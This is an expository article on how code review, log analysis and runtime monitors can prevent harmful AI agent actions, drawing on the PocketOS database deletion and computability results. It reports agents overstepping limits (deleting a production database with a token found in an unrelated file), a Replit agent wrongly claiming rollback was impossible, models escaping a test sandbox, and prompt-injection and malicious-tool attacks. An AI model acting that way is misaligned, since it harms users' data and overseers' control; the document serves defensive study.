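# Code review, log analysis and runtime interception in preventing harmful actions by AI agents

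## How an AI agent acts and when its actions can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. A chatbot only returns text to its user, but an agent can also search files, run commands, send email and use login credentials, so its mistakes can change things outside the conversation.

People who build and operate AI agents try to prevent harmful actions in several ways. In pre-deployment code review, people or programs examine an agent's code and configuration before anyone uses the agent. In log analysis, people study the records of finished runs, often with the help of software. In runtime interception, a check receives a proposed action before it takes effect and can allow, change, delay or block it.

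In an ordinary program, a programmer writes every operation in advance, so if the program can delete a database, the code for doing so is in its source. An agent's model generates its actions during the run, based on the task and what it has read so far. A harmful action may therefore not appear in any file before the run starts, and it may be logged only after the damage is done.

### The agent loop

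The ordinary software around the model is the harness. It builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is a structured request by the model for the harness to do something, such as run a command. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness builds a prompt. It contains standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's task, descriptions of the available tools and the history of the run so far.
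2. The model produces text in reply. Part of that text may be a tool call: the name of a tool, plus arguments such as the exact command line to run.
3. The harness reads the call and runs it, with whatever permissions and credentials are within its reach.
4. The world changes. A file disappears, an email leaves, a server on another continent carries out a request.
5. The harness adds the result to the history and goes back to the first step. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, or when a person or a preset limit stops it.

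Between steps 2 and 3, the action exists only as text handled by ordinary software, so it can be intercepted. The enforcement point is the place where a system holds an action until a check either allows or blocks it. It can be in the harness, the operating system underneath, or the remote service that receives the request.

The standing instructions in step 1 influence what the model writes, but they are not such a barrier, because nothing in the basic loop checks the resulting call against them. Someone has to build that check separately.

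Step 5 also lets errors build on one another, because each result shapes the next choice. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata describes agents that make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation by acting on it. The loop can also run too fast for a person to follow. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reported that Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, which is more than 400 files a second.

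### Four moments for a check

Before deployment, a reviewer can examine the harness's source code, the list of tools, the standing instructions, and the files and credentials that the agent will be able to reach. The reviewer has time to think, and a repair made at this stage applies to every later run. However, the reviewer cannot see the agent's future actions, because nobody can tell from a model's internal numbers which commands it will issue on a task it has not yet received. Static analysis, the automated examination of a program without running it, has the same limitation.

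A check that runs just before an action takes effect has access to the exact call and the history that led to it. It still has to predict the consequences, usually within seconds, because the agent is waiting. The text of the call can be a poor guide to those consequences because a command that clears a temporary folder may differ from one that erases a customer archive by one word in a file path.

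After an action has run, a program can inspect the resulting state of the system, halt the loop before the next tool call and perhaps reverse the last step. Halting can prevent most of the harm when it would come from a long series of small actions, but it is too late when a single call does all the damage.

After the run, an analyst can review the transcript, which records messages, tool calls, results and, if the harness keeps it, the model's written reasoning. The analyst may also have complaints and outage reports by then, and can take a week to study an event that lasted seconds. The findings can only help with later runs.

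"Safety" covers several aims, so a safeguard can easily be credited with more than it does. Prevention stops the harmful event from happening. Detection means that somebody finds out about it. Confinement limits what an action can reach, whether or not anyone recognises the action as harmful. For example, an agent without network access cannot delete a remote database. Recovery restores what the action destroyed.

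A log alone can help people detect a harmful action but not prevent it, and a backup made beforehand only helps with recovery. Confinement can also fail. TechTarget reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave an isolated test environment and had then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

### Two ways for a check to be wrong

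The false negative rate of a check is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. The two rates have different denominators, which matters a good deal when dangerous actions are rare.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and the check has a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. On average, the check stops nine of the dangerous actions, misses one, and blocks about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its alarms are false, so a person handling them will soon expect each new alarm to be false.

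A stricter check usually misses fewer dangerous actions but blocks more safe ones. A check that blocks everything misses nothing, but it makes the agent useless. Even a small miss rate adds up over time. If a check misses one dangerous action in ten, and the misses are independent, it will more likely than not miss at least one of the first seven it faces.

Testers normally measure both rates only on actions that reach the check. A filter can therefore score perfectly even if the agent causes harm by a route that bypasses it.

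### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on a storage volume at Railway, a cloud hosting provider. PocketOS's founder and Railway have both published accounts, which agree on the central facts.

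*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is the account by Crane, the founder. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers get them. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. Deleting the volume required an API token, a string that proves to a service that the sender is allowed to act. The agent found a token in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single web request containing the command `volumeDelete` and the identifier of a volume.

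The volume held production data. Railway stored backups in the same volume, so they were lost too, and the newest copy Jer Crane could then find was three months old. Crane is also the source of the nine-second figure.

Abdelwahab's post for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, includes the same request. It confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that Railway's API, the interface programs use to send it commands, carried out the deletion immediately.

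Some retellings get details of this incident wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent used a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and then found the backups in a separate step. Both first-hand accounts contradict that. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, states that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic supplied the model. Leib (2026), in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, but correctly treats Cursor's maker and Anthropic as separate companies.

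Railway later recovered the data. Crane's essay describes three months of reservations as gone because it predates the recovery. Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said it took 30 minutes from when he and Crane made contact. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that Crane confirmed the recovery on the Monday.

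An action is irreversible if nothing the operator can do later will undo its effects. On the Saturday, the deletion looked irreversible to Crane, and it had also made the customer's own backups look unavailable on screen. But Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, as Abdelwahab explains, and could still reverse the deletion.

Recovery did not undo the disruption that Saturday, when people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

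#### What a reviewer could have seen

A reviewer who read every line of Cursor's source code would have found no instruction to delete a PocketOS volume, because the model wrote the deletion request during the run. The reviewer would have learned more from examining the agent's environment, which let it send web requests from the command line and access a file containing a working token.

Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups and that the API command was permanent. Another customer had lost a volume through the same command on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, and a Railway employee pointed out the warning about permanence to them in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*. Removing the token from the machine would have prevented deletion by this route.

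The hard part was knowing what the token could do. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and complains that Railway's token screen had no warning that the token could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab concedes that the screen did not make the right choice obvious.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively unlimited. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, for a single workspace or a single project, down to one environment within it. Both are partly right, because the tokens do differ in how much of an account they reach, but none on the list is limited to domains. A token for the staging environment alone might have prevented the deletion, depending on how Railway had assigned the volume between staging and production, which neither writer makes clear.

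#### Which check could have stopped the call

Once the model had written the request, the whole danger was visible in one short command. A check in the harness could have matched the word `volumeDelete` or held the command at an approval prompt until a person agreed. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising guardrails against destructive commands of this kind. Neither account explains why those guardrails did not stop the command.

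One of the agent's written instructions, which it later quoted to Crane, forbade destructive commands in git, the version control system, unless the user asked for them. Software that strictly enforced this rule would still have allowed the web request to Railway, because the request was not a git command.

Railway's API was the better place for a check because the request had to go through it, whichever program sent it. Railway also had the only records connecting the volume identifier with a live database. The harness lacked those records, and the identifier is a meaningless string to anyone reading the command.

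Crane wanted the API to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, for instance through a text message to the owner. A plain "are you sure?" would probably have achieved little, since an agent that can send one request can send a second to confirm it. Either Crane's confirmation or a token without permission to delete volumes would have stopped the call without anyone having to foresee what the agent would try.

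A check just after the call could not have prevented the deletion. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is fast, but the database was already gone. Volumes that customers deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while deletions through the API had no such delay.

#### What the log showed afterwards

The record of the run contained the request and the steps before it: the staging task, the credential mismatch and the search for a token. This is enough to classify the deletion as an overeager action, which is one meant to help with the task but that goes beyond what the user authorised. The record is weaker evidence of why the model chose to delete anything.

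When Crane asked the agent about the deletion, it replied that it had guessed only staging would be affected, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats this as a confession. Live Science objects that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and in the conversation. The agent generated this reply on request after the deletion, and the reply may or may not match what led to the deletion.

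In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted user Jason Lemkin's database and then told him that a rollback would not work. But Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually.

Railway could make its repair without knowing why the agent acted, because the request and the code that carried it out were enough to show that deletions through the API lacked a delay. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would now also stay recoverable for 48 hours.

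## What reviewing an agent's code before deployment can find

A review before deployment covers more than an agent's main program, and the largest item is usually the harness. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of the harness that stand between the model and the computer: the code that builds prompts, parses the model's replies, dispatches tool calls, loads add-ons, writes to the agent's memory, makes network requests and checks permissions. In an agent that runs on a user's own machine, each of these parts has the same privileges as the whole agent, so the effects of a mistake in one part are not confined to that part.

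The reviewer also reads the tool definitions, prompt templates and permissions. Each tool definition consists of a name, a description for the model, a list of arguments and the code that runs when the model calls the tool. Prompt templates are fixed text with gaps that the harness fills during a run, and the reviewer checks whether text from outsiders can end up among the standing instructions. Permissions determine which folders, accounts and credentials the agent can use.

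Many agents get some of their tools from tool servers, which are separate programs often written by third parties. Agents usually connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A configuration file lists the servers and the folders and passwords that each one receives. These settings deserve close review because, when *HarnessRisk* (2026) compared attacks on different phases of an agent's life, attacks on the configuration phase had the highest average success rate on every harness tested.

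### Following data from source to sink

Many flaws in agent code have the same form: text from an untrusted source ends up in an operation that can do damage. Taint analysis is a kind of static analysis that searches for such paths. For an agent, it works like this:

1. The analyser marks the sources, which are the places where untrusted data enters the program. In a web application these might be form fields. In an agent they include the arguments of tool functions, because the model writes them.
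2. It follows the flow. If the program copies untrusted data into a variable or joins it to other text, the result is untrusted too.
3. It looks for code that makes the data safe, such as a comparison with a list of allowed values.
4. It reports any flow that reaches a sink without such protection. A sink is a dangerous operation, such as running a shell command or a database query.

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) illustrates the method with three tools that contain the same command-running operation. One tool passes its argument to the command. Another first overwrites the argument with a fixed value, so the original never reaches the command. The third checks the argument against a list of allowed values. A search for the operation alone would report all three. Cui's analyser found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 agent projects and traced a source for 41% of them. The rest may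 be harmless, or the analyser may have missed their sources.

The model's output counts as untrusted even if the user and the developer are honest, because the model also reads text from other people. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw, a widely used personal AI assistant. An attacker sends a message containing a command that prints the computer's password file. If the model copies the command into a tool call, the harness runs it.

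Taint analysis traces data by reading code, so it can't follow data through a model, where there is no code between the prompt and the reply. Xu and colleagues report that two widely used analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, never treat the reply as a source of untrusted data, so they miss every flow that passes through the model. Marking every reply as untrusted produces many false alarms.

The researchers' own method, PRISM, classifies whether the model copies, rewords, summarises or ignores the text in each gap of a prompt template, or reduces it to a score. They compared approaches using F1, which combines recall (the share of real flaws that an analyser reports) with precision (the share of its reports that are correct). Marking everything as a flaw scored 47.5%, the best existing alternative 62.8% and PRISM 81.7%. However, PRISM's categories are based on plausible, ordinary inputs, and an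 attacker may choose an input that the model handles differently.

An untrusted page can influence an agent without leaving any text to trace. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that the page can affect which tool the agent chooses next, or that its influence can return from the agent's memory in a later session.

### How well the 2026 analysers perform

In *AGENT AUDIT*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) describe a scanner that combines taint analysis of Python code with searches for exposed credentials, excessive privileges and risky tool-server settings. They tested it on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised six false alarms, for a recall of 95% and a precision of 87%. Semgrep, a general code analyser, found 10 and raised no false alarms. Much of the difference came from flaws that general analysers hardly cover. Semgrep found none of the 10 flaws in tool-server configuration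 and one of the 12 exposed credentials.

The test was small, and the team that built the scanner also assembled the samples. Agent Audit follows data only within one function, so it can miss a flow that passes through a helper function.

Zhang, Li and colleagues built ClawAudit, which adds rules about agent harnesses to Semgrep and CodeQL. They collected 446 published security flaws in OpenClaw, wrote the rules from the 229 that appeared before April 2026, and then ran them once on the 217 later ones. The rules raised recall on the later flaws from 21.7% to 66.8% with Semgrep and from 13.8% to 75.1% with CodeQL. Recall on the earlier flaws was similar, so the rules were not simply fitted to the cases they came from.

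The scoring was generous, though, because a flaw counted as found if a rule fired anywhere in a file that the repair later changed. On the whole of OpenClaw, which has 16,433 code files, each version of ClawAudit produced at least about 3,500 reports, so some of the matches in the test were probably luck. Zhang, Li and colleagues checked 50 of these reports by hand and judged six correct, a precision of 12%. Even a report judged correct showed only that the code matched the rule's pattern, not that anyone could exploit it.

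Some flaws can't be seen from the code alone, such as a command missing from a list of forbidden commands. A reader can only spot the omission by knowing what the list should contain. OpenClaw had 16 flaws of this type, and ClawAudit found at most half of them.

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower fault, loops in which an agent can keep calling its model or tools without limit. In one project, a planner requested a plan from the model and retried whenever it could not parse the reply. The code did not cap the retries, so a series of malformed replies could run up costs indefinitely.

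The detector IAL-Scan reconstructs an agent's loops, including those that a software framework creates without a visible loop in the project's own code. It then checks whether a firm limit covers the whole of each loop. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a firm limit, because the model may never produce that output.

The static part of IAL-Scan flagged 340 loops in 6,549 projects. A language model narrowed these down to 74, and human reviewers confirmed 68, a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms were loops with limits that the detector had failed to recognise. Recall is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the unbounded loops in these projects. It is at most 91%, because the team checked the reports of two AI code readers and found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed.

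One of these readers, a coding agent, found 50 of the 68 confirmed loops, but it timed out or failed on 75 of 264 projects. The comparison favours IAL-Scan because the 68 loops came from its own reports. The language model that filters IAL-Scan's results is also somewhat inconsistent, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the real faults in three runs on the same 340 loops.

Precision therefore ranges from 12% for ClawAudit on live code to 92% for IAL-Scan. Much of this gap comes from IAL-Scan's filter, without which its precision would have been 20%. Precision also depends on the type of flaw. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the code of 14,353 public tool servers and checked samples of the results by hand. Precision was 93% for software dependencies without a fixed version, which are visible in the text of a file, but 17% for command injection, where the danger depends on what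 the program later does with a value.

These analysers mostly look for accidents. Deliberately malicious tools are harder to catch, so a clean scan is weak evidence that an unfamiliar tool is safe. Such tools are a serious danger because a tool normally inherits the agent's access to files and credentials. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on several thousand malicious tools, many of which also did the useful job they advertised. A commercial malware-scanning service missed nearly all of them. Detectors designed for agent tools caught some types of malicious behaviour fairly often but missed most examples of others. Treating a tool as malicious if any of the six detectors flagged it caught far more, but also flagged more than half of the harmless code repositories.

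### The same agent with two different tools

Suppose an agent answers customers' questions about their orders, and its only tool runs any database query that the model writes:

```python
def run_query(sql):
    cursor.execute(sql)
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

The argument `sql` is a source, and it passes unchanged into the sink `cursor.execute`. An analyser will correctly report this flow. The line that looks up an order would also run a command to delete every customer record, if the database account allows it.

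The reviewer can't tell from the code whether the model will ever write that command, and can only warn that the tool is dangerous. Even for ordinary programs, no analyser can determine everything about future behaviour.

Now suppose the developer replaces the tool with this one:

```python
def order_status(order_id):
    cursor.execute(
        "SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = %s",
        (order_id,))
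    return cursor.fetchone()
```

The model now supplies only an order number. The database library keeps that value separate from the query's instructions, so if the model supplied a deletion command instead, the database would search for it as an order number and find no match. The reviewer can conclude that this tool deletes nothing and reads only from the `orders` table, whichever model is used and whatever a customer writes.

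The scanner Agent Audit starts with a confidence of 0.90 for a flaw in a tool function, and cuts this to a fifth if the code passes the value separately, as `order_status` does. The first tool would therefore score 0.90 and produce a warning, while `order_status` would score 0.18, low enough for the scanner to suppress the report.

The reviewer's conclusion covers only this route. If the agent could also use a command line and find a database password, it could still delete the records. The narrow tool also returns the status of any order, including another customer's. Preventing that requires checking the order number against the account of the customer who is asking.

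The operator could also settle the first case by giving `run_query` a database account that is only allowed to read the `orders` table. An analyser would still warn about the unchanged code, because the restriction is in the database. Cui notes that AgentSecGraph, the analyser in that study, does not infer such permissions, so a person would have to look them up.

The narrow tool makes the agent less useful. The agent could use `run_query` to count the orders that arrived late in March, but if it had only `order_status`, the developer would have to write another tool for that.

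### What can change after the review

An agent's behaviour can change after a review even if nobody edits the code that the reviewer read.

If the operator switches to a new model, the agent may behave differently even if the harness code stays the same. *ActBench* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models in the same harness, on ordinary tasks in which the agent came across hostile content. The attacks succeeded in 10.1% of runs with the most resistant model and 94.4% with the least resistant. Between two successive models from the developer MiniMax, the rate fell from 75.4% to 25.0%, but the harness code gave no sign of whether it would rise or fall. *Build or Adopt?* (2026), which examines agents that test car software at Volvo, adds that a new model in an old harness may stop earlier than its predecessor or repeat an action that the predecessor did only once.

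The content that the agent reads changes all the time. Yao and colleagues built pairs of cases with the same task, configuration and starting state, differing only in a piece of text that the agent would read during its work. That text was often enough to turn a harmless run into a harmful one, though a code reviewer would have seen the same agent in both cases.

Tool servers can change without notice. Kraishan found that 51.1% of the 8,900 public MCP servers with more than one published version had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. Kraishan also found 370 that had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the protocol does not tell existing users about them. The public registry does not record tool definitions, so nobody can use it to check whether those have changed.

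*MCP-38* (2026) describes a hostile version of this called a "rug pull", in which a server passes a security review and then swaps in harmful tool descriptions or code. Version numbers don't reliably reveal changes in a server's behavior. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same requests to 16 servers over 77 days, and seven tools began to respond differently while every server's recorded version stayed the same. Some of these changes were harmless, for example in a tool that reports current conditions. Kraishan recommends that the user's software record each server's host and a fingerprint of its packages at first use, then warn if either changes. This would detect a new host or package, but not a change to a program running on someone else's machine.

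The agent may gain access to new credentials. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task. If someone saves such a file the day after a review, the agent can do more than the reviewer thought, even though its code hasn't changed.

Finally, an agent that can run commands can write a new program and run it. The operator could scan each program automatically, but current analysers are poor at this. In one test in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), 80.0–83.3% of the programs that the analysers flagged were insecure, but so were 81.1–87.3% of all the programs tested. A flagged program was therefore about as likely to be insecure as one picked at random.

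Updates to the harness raise a similar problem. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) tested updates to the harness of a personal agent that ran on the small model Qwen3-14B. Before the updates, 21 of 140 attacks led to a violation. When updates were judged only by usefulness, the number rose to 39 with one kind of update and 55 with another. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent had no violations before the updates and at most one afterwards. An operator who allows such updates would need to repeat the review for each one.

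### What review can remove

Review is most valuable when it leads someone to remove a dangerous capability. Replacing `run_query` with `order_status` protects the database even if the agent later runs on a different model or receives a hostile message that the reviewer did not foresee. The protection fails if the agent gains another route to the database, so the operator still has to keep track of the agent's tools and credentials.

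Removing a capability also makes the remaining checks easier. A runtime check on `run_query` has to classify each new query as safe or dangerous, and it will sometimes block safe queries and allow dangerous ones. With `order_status`, the check mainly has to confirm that the order belongs to the customer, which a program can do by comparing two account numbers.

Many of the problems that review finds are simple to fix. The most common serious weakness in Kraishan's scan was a tool server open to the network without proper access control, which affected about 6.8% of servers after correction for false alarms. Typical causes were settings that accept connections from anywhere or turn off the login, and Kraishan suggests that safer defaults in the software templates would be the easiest fix. The scan found no undisguised instructions planted in tool descriptions, although that attack has received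 much more discussion. It could have missed disguised instructions.

The checks that will run alongside the agent are also code, so they need review too. Zhang, Li and colleagues warn of permission checks that come after the action they are supposed to control. A reviewer can see this fault from the order of the lines in the source code, and moving the check before the action fixes it.

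## What can be proved before a program runs and what can only be enforced while it runs

No code analyser can be right about the behaviour of every program, though better engineering will reduce the errors. A check that runs when the program acts avoids part of this problem because it only has to judge the next step. Computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely which rules each kind of check can enforce.

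### Rice's theorem

A question about programs is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and gives the right answer for every program. Under Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, any question about what programs do, rather than how their text is written, is undecidable unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever delete the database, although an algorithm can check whether a program's text contains the word `delete`.

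No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever delete the database. For any program A, we can write a second program that simulates A, without letting A touch the database, and then deletes the database. The second program deletes the database only if A finishes, so an algorithm that could decide deletion for every program could also decide whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

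Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that fits in a few lines. Adapted to a database, it looks like this:

```python
n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n = n + 2
delete_database()
```

The program deletes the database only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture states that no such number exists, but this was still unproved when Pérez-Acle's paper appeared in November 2026. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so any test run of practical length will look harmless.

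*The Two Boundaries* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to agents that write and run their own code. It argues that if an agent has an unrestricted programming language, it is impossible to govern the agent by analysing its programs. This is true if the analyser must judge every program correctly. But an analyser can still judge many programs correctly, including simple ones such as the `order_status` tool, and reject those it cannot judge.

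### A model of checks before and during a run

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, compare static analysis and runtime monitoring within one mathematical model. A program in the model has three tapes, which are strips of storage that hold symbols:

- The input tape holds whatever the program learns only as it runs, such as user input and the outcomes of random choices. The checker cannot see it in advance.
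- The work tape is the program's own memory, which the checker cannot read directly.
- The trace tape lists the events that the checker can observe, in order.

The checker also has access to the program's code and receives each input symbol when the program reads it. It can therefore compute what the program would do next for each possible input symbol.

An execution is the whole sequence of events that a program produces on one input. Many policies consist of a test applied to each execution. A program satisfies such a policy if every execution it could produce passes the test. A single failing execution violates the policy, even if the input that causes it never occurs in practice.

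One example protects the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. Cells 0 to 511 of the work tape stand for the boot sector, and writing to any of them produces an event on the trace. An execution passes the test if its trace contains none of those 512 events.

A static analyser must accept or reject a program in finite time, before the program runs, so the policies it can enforce are exactly the decidable ones. "The program finishes within 100 steps" is decidable because a program can read at most 100 input symbols in that time, so the analyser can simulate it on every possible input of that length. The boot-sector policy, like database deletion, is undecidable because a program could carry out any calculation and then write to cell 0.

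A monitor can enforce the boot-sector policy anyway. Before each step, it checks whether that step would write to one of the 512 cells, and if so it stops the program. Each check is finite, and no forbidden write ever happens. The monitor does not have to determine whether the program as a whole is safe, which even a million harmless steps would not prove.

Hamlen and colleagues also show that every policy a monitor can enforce belongs to a class called coRE (co-recursively enumerable). For a policy in this class, some algorithm rejects every violating program after a finite time but may run forever on a compliant one. In the proof, the algorithm goes through all the finite beginnings of the program's executions and tests them one by one. If the program violates the policy, the search eventually reaches a beginning that fails the test; otherwise it never ends.

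Every decidable policy is also in this class, and a monitor can enforce it by running the static analysis as soon as the program loads. Monitors can therefore enforce strictly more policies than static analysers can, provided both have the same information.

### What is on an agent's input tape

If the harness counts as the program, an agent's input tape holds the user's messages, the pages it fetches, the results of its tool calls and the text the model generates. Models usually generate text by sampling, choosing each piece at random according to calculated probabilities. A reviewer with access to the model's internal numbers could instead count the model as part of the program, but the random choices and the outside text would still be on the tape.

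Hamlen and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a checker can fail. It may be unable to observe the events that matter, and then every other checker with the same view will fail too. Or it may have the information but lack the computing power to compute the right answer, a problem that a different checker might be able to overcome.

For real agents, missing information is usually a bigger problem than undecidability. Rice's theorem is about programs with unlimited time and memory, but operators can limit an agent's running time and number of tool calls. Every question about what a program does within those limits is decidable in principle.

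Finding the answer may still take a lot of computation. Pérez-Acle proves that for any checker that is always right, there is a program that takes about as much work to check as to run for its full time allowance. The program runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Such programs seem to be rare unless someone, such as an attacker, writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% performed a forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, running each for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but running each for 128 steps missed none, whatever the program's length. These figures leave out programs whose true behaviour could not be established, and random programs are not much like agent code.

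A static checker cannot predict an action that depends on future input, however much computing power it has. It can determine that the `run_query` tool allows deletions, but not whether the model will request one after reading a message that a customer has not yet sent.

Checking every possible reply would not help either. A model that writes a reply of 100 tokens, with 100,000 options for each, has 10<sup>500</sup> possible replies. Even a complete check would only confirm that some of them delete records.

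A runtime check can inspect the actual input, but it can still lack information, as the harness did in the PocketOS case. A check in the harness could have blocked every volume deletion, but to block only deletions of production volumes, it would have had to look up each volume at Railway.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) reports an experiment that separates failures caused by missing information from failures to use it. Ray took one tool call from each of 123 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, and paired it with two histories. In one, the instruction came from the user, and in the other the same words came from an untrusted tool result. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance, because the calls were identical. When the judges also saw where the instruction came from, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score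 in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. The figure was 56.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 50% for one with half a billion, so the smaller models made little or no use of the information.

Pérez-Acle calls the obstacle in the impossibility theorem "computational, not informational", but the gatekeeper in that paper receives the complete code of a program that makes no random choices and, for the rule against a forbidden operation, also receives the input. Someone reviewing an agent before deployment has much less information. The theorem is more relevant later, when a check is used to decide whether to run a program the agent has written.

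### Accepting only programs that are easy to judge

A static analyser can prevent violations of an undecidable policy by enforcing a stricter, decidable one. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a policy requiring every program to finish eventually. An analyser could accept only programs that finish within 100 steps. Every accepted program would comply, but the analyser would also reject a harmless program that needs 101 steps.

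The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, runs small add-on programs called eBPF programs only if its verifier can prove they are safe. As a result, it rejects some safe programs.

Pérez-Acle measured how often a safety rule rejects safe programs, using abstract machines small enough to give exact answers. The rule accepted only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere, and it never let an unsafe one through. It accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. The rule is deliberately crude, and a better one would reject fewer safe machines. Replacing `run_query` with `order_status` similarly blocks some safe queries along with the unsafe ones.

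Static analysis also does not slow the program down, and it finds problems before any work has begun. A runtime monitor may detect a violation arbitrarily late. If it stops an agent halfway through moving customer records between two databases, someone may have to roll back the transfer.

### What monitors cannot enforce

A safety property requires that some specified bad event never happens during a run. More exactly, any execution that violates the property does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation. Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that monitors which can only halt a program can enforce safety properties and no others.

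"The agent never sends the customer list outside the company" is a safety property, while "the agent eventually finishes its task" is a liveness property, which means that any finite run could be continued to satisfy it. No monitor can enforce that the agent eventually finishes, because an agent that has worked for a week without success might succeed in the next minute. An operator can instead enforce a limit of, say, 50 tool calls, which guarantees that the agent stops but not that it finishes the task.

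Hamlen and colleagues describe another policy that monitors cannot enforce. A directory contains a file whose existence must stay secret, and untrusted programs can list the directory. A program satisfies the policy if it behaves exactly as it would without the file. Checking this requires comparing two runs, one with the file and one without, but a monitor observes only the run that takes place. Simulating the other run alongside does not solve the problem, because two equivalent runs can proceed at different speeds and the monitor might have to wait indefinitely for one to catch up.

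Program rewriting, which changes the program before it runs, can enforce this policy. The rewriter replaces the directory listing with one that leaves out the secret file, so it doesn't need to determine whether the original program would have reacted to the file. In an agent, the harness could similarly remove a secret from a tool's result before the model receives it.

A monitor also cannot enforce some policies in the coRE class, because it would detect the violation too late. Suppose a service lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. When the program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. The policy forbids a program from using the resource after sending that signal. A monitor that waits for a forbidden use will detect it only when two programs already have the resource. To prevent this, the monitor would have to hold back the signal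 until it had determined that the program would never use the resource again, which is undecidable.

Hamlen and colleagues conclude that monitors can properly enforce the policies that are both in coRE and enforceable by rewriting. Their classification includes these cases:

| Policy | Static analysis | Monitor | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program finishes within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
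| The program never writes to the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| The program behaves as if the secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| The program finishes on at least one input | No | No | No |

### Edit automata

A monitor may be able to do more than halt the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, monitors that can suppress an action or insert one on the program's behalf. In the paper, a monitor must be sound, meaning that the actions it outputs always obey the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the policy.

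Ray illustrates the extra power with the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can enforce it as follows:

1. The program attempts a payment. The automaton suppresses it, but lets the program continue as if the payment had gone through.
2. If the program later attempts the confirmation, the automaton inserts the payment it was holding and then lets the confirmation through.
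3. If the confirmation never comes, the payment never leaves.

The rule that a confirmation must follow the payment is not a safety property, because a run that violates it by containing only the payment can be repaired by a later confirmation. A monitor that can only allow or block each action cannot enforce this rule, because it cannot make the program confirm after allowing the payment, and blocking the payment disrupts runs in which the confirmation would have followed.

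Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce nearly all "renewal properties". An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do, so during a valid infinite run the automaton repeatedly reaches points where it can release the actions it has held back. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties.

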